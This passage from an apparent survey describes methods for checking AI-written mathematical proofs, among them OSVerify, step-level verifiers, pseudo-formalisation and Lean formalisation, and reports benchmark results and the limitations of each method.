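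### Proposing errors and then checking them

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) designed OSVerify for a future in which AI systems write far more proofs than experts can read. Valid proofs of hard problems are rare, so discarding one is a serious loss. The researchers therefore limit the share of valid proofs that the program may reject, for example to 5%, and try to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

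The program works in four stages:

1. A language model divides the proof into two parts and usually divides each part once more.
2. A proposer looks for errors in the whole proof, then in each half and each quarter. It always has the complete proof, but its instructions tell it which part to concentrate on.
3. A validator takes one proposed error at a time, again with the complete proof, and decides whether it is unreal, minor or substantial. It repeats this 16 times.
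4. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one proposed error received. The program rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold.

Suppose the proposer raises three objections, and the validator calls them substantial in 2, 5 and 14 of the 16 trials. The proof's score is the highest of these shares, 14/16 or 0.875, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject it. Using the highest share instead of an average prevents good steps from offsetting a fatal error.

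The design relies on the idea that it is easier to confirm a specific error than to find one. Nie and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b on research-level proofs, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors. They then compared OSVerify with a vote among 16 whole-proof judgments by the same model. The table gives the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones:

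| Benchmark | Invalid and valid proofs | Whole-proof vote | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 58 and 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (the olympiad proofs discussed earlier) | 163 and 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 59 and 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Whether this saves experts much work depends on how rare valid proofs are. If a share p of the proofs is valid, and the program rejects a share r of the invalid ones and a share e of the valid ones, the experts read on average

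1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − e))

proofs for each valid one they receive. With one valid proof in a hundred and the figures for research problems, that is about 68 proofs after a whole-proof vote and 45 after OSVerify. The saving is real, but the experts would still read 44 wrong proofs for every right one.

Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same proofs they report results for, which makes all the methods look better than they would on new proofs. With 35 valid research proofs, the 5% limit allows only one wrong rejection, so a single proof can change the results substantially. They deliberately used weak models in these tests and stronger ones in the case studies. But the case studies include no count of false alarms, and Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, presents them as selected results.

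OSVerify checks a proof in detail while keeping the complete proof available at every level. Nie and colleagues designed it this way because a checker that sees only a fragment may object to something that the rest of the proof explains.

### A reader for the whole argument

Google's Stellar Colosseum splits these two jobs between its local reviewers and its global verifier. The global verifier checks for definitions that change during the proof, missing cases, wrong conclusions and conditions that later steps ignore. For example, a local reviewer might accept section 4 on condition that a certain set is finite, and section 6 might then use the result for any set. A reviewer who knows the result of section 4 but not its condition may find nothing wrong with section 6.

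The global verifier consists of several independent reviews, which the system merges without a majority vote. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof. For a fault between sections, the report must identify both the section that supplies a result and the section that uses it. This describes an error that spans sections better than a label on a single step, and shows which parts may need rewriting.

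Lin and colleagues did not test the global verifier separately. On TCS-Bench, a collection of 300 theorems from computer science conferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% by itself and 54.0% within Colosseum. But Colosseum also explores several strategies, plans the sections and retries those that fail, and any of these could account for the gain.

Another of their experiments is more informative about reading proofs as a whole. Colosseum produced one proof of each theorem with Gemini 3.1 Pro and another with Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the Flash proofs were correct 55.0% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash then critiqued each Pro proof eight times. If it judged the proof correct at least five times, the researchers submitted that proof, and otherwise they submitted the Flash proof. This method gave 71.0% correct proofs. Choosing at random would have given about 54.5%, and choosing a correct proof whenever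 there was one would have given 77.3%.

When the researchers relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's internal verifier instead, they got 64.7%. Reading whole proofs therefore separates good proofs from bad ones, and in this experiment a fresh reader did this better than the system that had written the proof. The experiment doesn't show which errors the critiques caught. An automated grader with access to the published proofs scored all the results. It had agreed with experts on more than 90% of a separate set.

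### Whole-proof judges against a strict step checker

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) compared the two approaches on 21 AI-written proofs from the first round of First Proof. Experts had found 11 valid and 10 invalid. The invalid ones included OpenAI's proof for problem 2.

Sun's step checker is a language-model agent that has to expand each step in detail, listing what the step takes from the proof, which outside results it uses and what routine background it needs. Every outside result needs a proof or a precise source. An assumption made for one case can be used only until that case ends, which guards against outdated premises like Kempe's.

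Each step begins as "open". The agent marks it "verified" only when the expansion is complete, and "flawed" only when it can name a specific fault, which it must then confirm. A proof passes if every step is verified. It fails if the agent confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive attempts. A proof can therefore fail because doubts about a step remain unresolved, whereas an ordinary judge can accept a step because it seems plausible.

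Sun ran each checker three times. For an invalid proof, a checker had to name an offending step as well as reject the proof. The average results were:

| Checker | Valid proofs accepted, out of 11 | Invalid proofs caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.33 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Strict step checker | 8 | 10 |

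All the checkers except the strict one accepted an invalid proof by Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent. Aletheia was trying to show that certain groups cannot be the fundamental group of a particular kind of closed manifold. It calculated the same number in two ways, got 1 or −1 one way and 0 the other, and concluded that no such manifold exists.

The second route used a rule about Euler characteristics. For a shape built from finitely many pieces, the Euler characteristic is an alternating count, such as corners minus edges plus faces. If one such shape covers another twice over, it has two pieces for each piece of the other, so its characteristic is twice the other's. Aletheia's proof applied this rule to spaces with infinitely many pieces, where it can fail. This was an ordinary error in one step, since the proof stated the false rule in a single sentence. The rule sounded like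 a textbook fact, and a checker is more likely to catch such an error if it has to find a proof or a source for every fact of this kind.

The strict checker also rejected three valid proofs because their writers hadn't stated the conventions they used. One divides by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which experts in the field take to be positive, although the stated conditions allow them to be zero. In another, experts assume that a group is "linear", although the general definition doesn't require it. These are missing premises that a specialist supplies without noticing, much like the uncited premises in Ansari and Liza's logic exercises.

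A sample of 21 proofs is too small to rank the methods firmly. The strict checker and the plain sentence-by-sentence check each judged 18 correctly. Sun found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when simply told to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects the model had learned from online discussions of First Proof, which is plausible, but a better prompt may also have helped.

The scoring rule also limits the comparison. Each of the ten invalid proofs must contain a step that a checker can identify as wrong, or nobody could have scored full marks. So OpenAI's mistake in problem 2 was visible in a single step. The study is evidence that close reading finds more false steps, but it can't show whether close reading finds errors that no single step shows.

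### Steps that carry their own premises

Sun's agent collects the premises of a step while checking it. Pseudo-formalisation, the block method that Barkallah and colleagues used on olympiad proofs, attaches the premises before checking begins, when a model rewrites the proof.

The rewritten proof also includes two diagrams. One shows which blocks use the conclusions of which others. It must not contain a loop, which rules out circular arguments. The other shows which premises each block inherits. If a section begins "let S be a vector space", every block in that section inherits this premise. A block can't inherit from two separate sections, because their assumptions might conflict.

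For each block, the verifier checks whether the proof establishes the conclusion, and whether the writer has shown that an earlier result's conditions hold before using it. In Anna's shopping plan, "£40 covers the shoes" would come with the condition that Anna has £40 when she reaches the shoe shop. The block that joins the two purchases would have to show that she does, which it couldn't. The verifier still sees only a small part of the proof at a time, but that part now includes the information that was missing.

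This check depends on how well the model rewrites the proof. A model that overlooks the condition won't write it down, and one that corrects a faulty step without saying so will make a bad proof look good. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have a model compare the rewritten proof with the original and correct any differences. They suggest that models could eventually write proofs in this format from the start.

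The attached premises seem to matter more than the small size of the blocks. A model that checked the original steps of olympiad proofs one at a time did worse than the full method, whether or not it was also given the rest of the proof.

Errors in research papers are much harder to find. The researchers collected 100 papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later corrected. About 40% of the errors went unnoticed even after eight runs, although pseudo-formalisation found more than direct reading did. Referees had found 24 errors in 16 solutions from First Proof's second round. A single run of GPT-5.5 found 66% of these with pseudo-formalisation and 54% without it, a difference of about three errors. About three-quarters of the objections were right in both cases.

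For the First Proof solutions, Barkallah and colleagues added a separate check that the main theorem matches the problem. This check has to consider the argument as a whole, because a proof of the wrong statement may be correct in every block.

Nie and colleagues combined pseudo-formalisation with OSVerify's validator on Hard2Verify. When no valid proof could be rejected, adding the validator raised the share of invalid proofs caught from 0% to 92.6%. Most of this improvement depends on a single valid proof, because pseudo-formalisation alone already caught 89.6% when it could reject 5% of the valid proofs, which here means one.

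Small doubts about each block also add up. Liu describes Danus, a system in which AI agents build a proof from facts that a fresh verifier has accepted. In one project it collected 3,157 facts, of which the main theorem needed 499. If each accepted fact independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 499 were right would be only 61%. A later system, Pharos, assigns harder facts to stronger models, and one of its proofs used only 4 of its 273 accepted facts. At the same rate, the chance that all 4 were right would be 99.6%, though harder facts are presumably more likely to be wrong. When the verifier in Danus finds a bad fact, the system can at least remove it and everything that depends on it.

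### Why a proof assistant's checks add up

A proof assistant such as Lean avoids this accumulation because it accepts only steps that follow strictly. A chain of valid steps is itself valid as long as terms, quantifiers and premises stay fixed throughout, and Lean's language fixes all three.

In Lean, a defined term has the same definition wherever it appears. Lean stores a theorem with all its quantifiers and conditions, and anyone who uses the theorem has to prove those conditions for the objects at hand. If a number N depends on x, the formal expression includes that dependence, so a later line can't treat N as one number that works for every x. A proof by cases is incomplete until every case is proved. Omissions that readers could miss in a written proof therefore show up in Lean as unfinished tasks.

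Lean's kernel, a small program, checks the finished proof. It can check each piece separately because the piece's statement includes everything the piece depends on. Lean in effect enforces this completeness, whereas pseudo-formalisation relies on a language model to provide it.

*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how its author, a mathematician, asked GPT-5.6 Sol on 31 July 2026 to formalise the paper in Lean. The formalisation took eight days, and by the second day it had exposed gaps in two of the arguments. Several independent AI reviews had missed these gaps. The model repaired both the prose and the formal proofs.

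But the formal theorem was still not the theorem in the paper. On 9 August a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main result relied on extra conditions that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions. Lean had accepted a true statement, that the conclusion follows if these conditions also hold. It couldn't have detected the mismatch, because it had no information about what the paper was supposed to prove. Further work removed the conditions.

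### Whether the formal statement matches the text

A definition can cause a mismatch too. In Lean's main mathematical library, dividing by zero gives zero, so that division always has a value. The statement "There is a real number x for which 1/x = 0" is therefore a theorem in the library, because x = 0 satisfies it, although it is false under the usual definition of division. The formal proof is correct, but a reader who assumes the usual definition will misunderstand the result. A misplaced quantifier, like the one in the translation of Euler's theorem on primes, can mislead readers in the same way.

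How much an auditor still has to check depends on the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude formalised in 13 million lines, is a favourable case. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. To confirm that the theorem is true, an auditor can read the short formal statement, check which axioms the proof uses and leave the rest to the kernel. An odd definition deep inside the proof can't make the theorem false, though it may mean that some intermediate result is not quite what its name suggests.

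Checking the published proof of the theorem would be a much larger task. The auditor would have to match each printed definition and lemma with its formal counterpart, and the formal proof may differ from the printed one at any point. A formal proof can therefore show that a theorem is true without showing that every argument in the printed proof is right.

The statement to compare is more complicated for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that their solutions can blow up in finite time under an outside force, with about 230,000 lines of Lean. According to Liu, mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement captures the informal one. The formal theorem is proved either way, but its statement has to specify what counts as a solution, which forces are allowed and what "blow up" means, and any of these could be wider or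 narrower than in the informal statement. In the abc dispute, finding the right formal statement has been most of the work.

Some mathematicians now build on the formal theorem rather than the prose. For *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), a number theorist needed a result from an OpenAI manuscript and relied on its Lean proof instead of its text. The number theorist checked which axioms the formal proof used, since Lean accepts axioms without proof, and had an independent kernel, nanoda, check the proof again. Lean's own kernel had a bug in 2026, so a second kernel is a sensible precaution.

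In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. Instead of a conventional paper, Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. Readers need to check that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, but they don't have to follow the argument to know that it is true, only to understand why.
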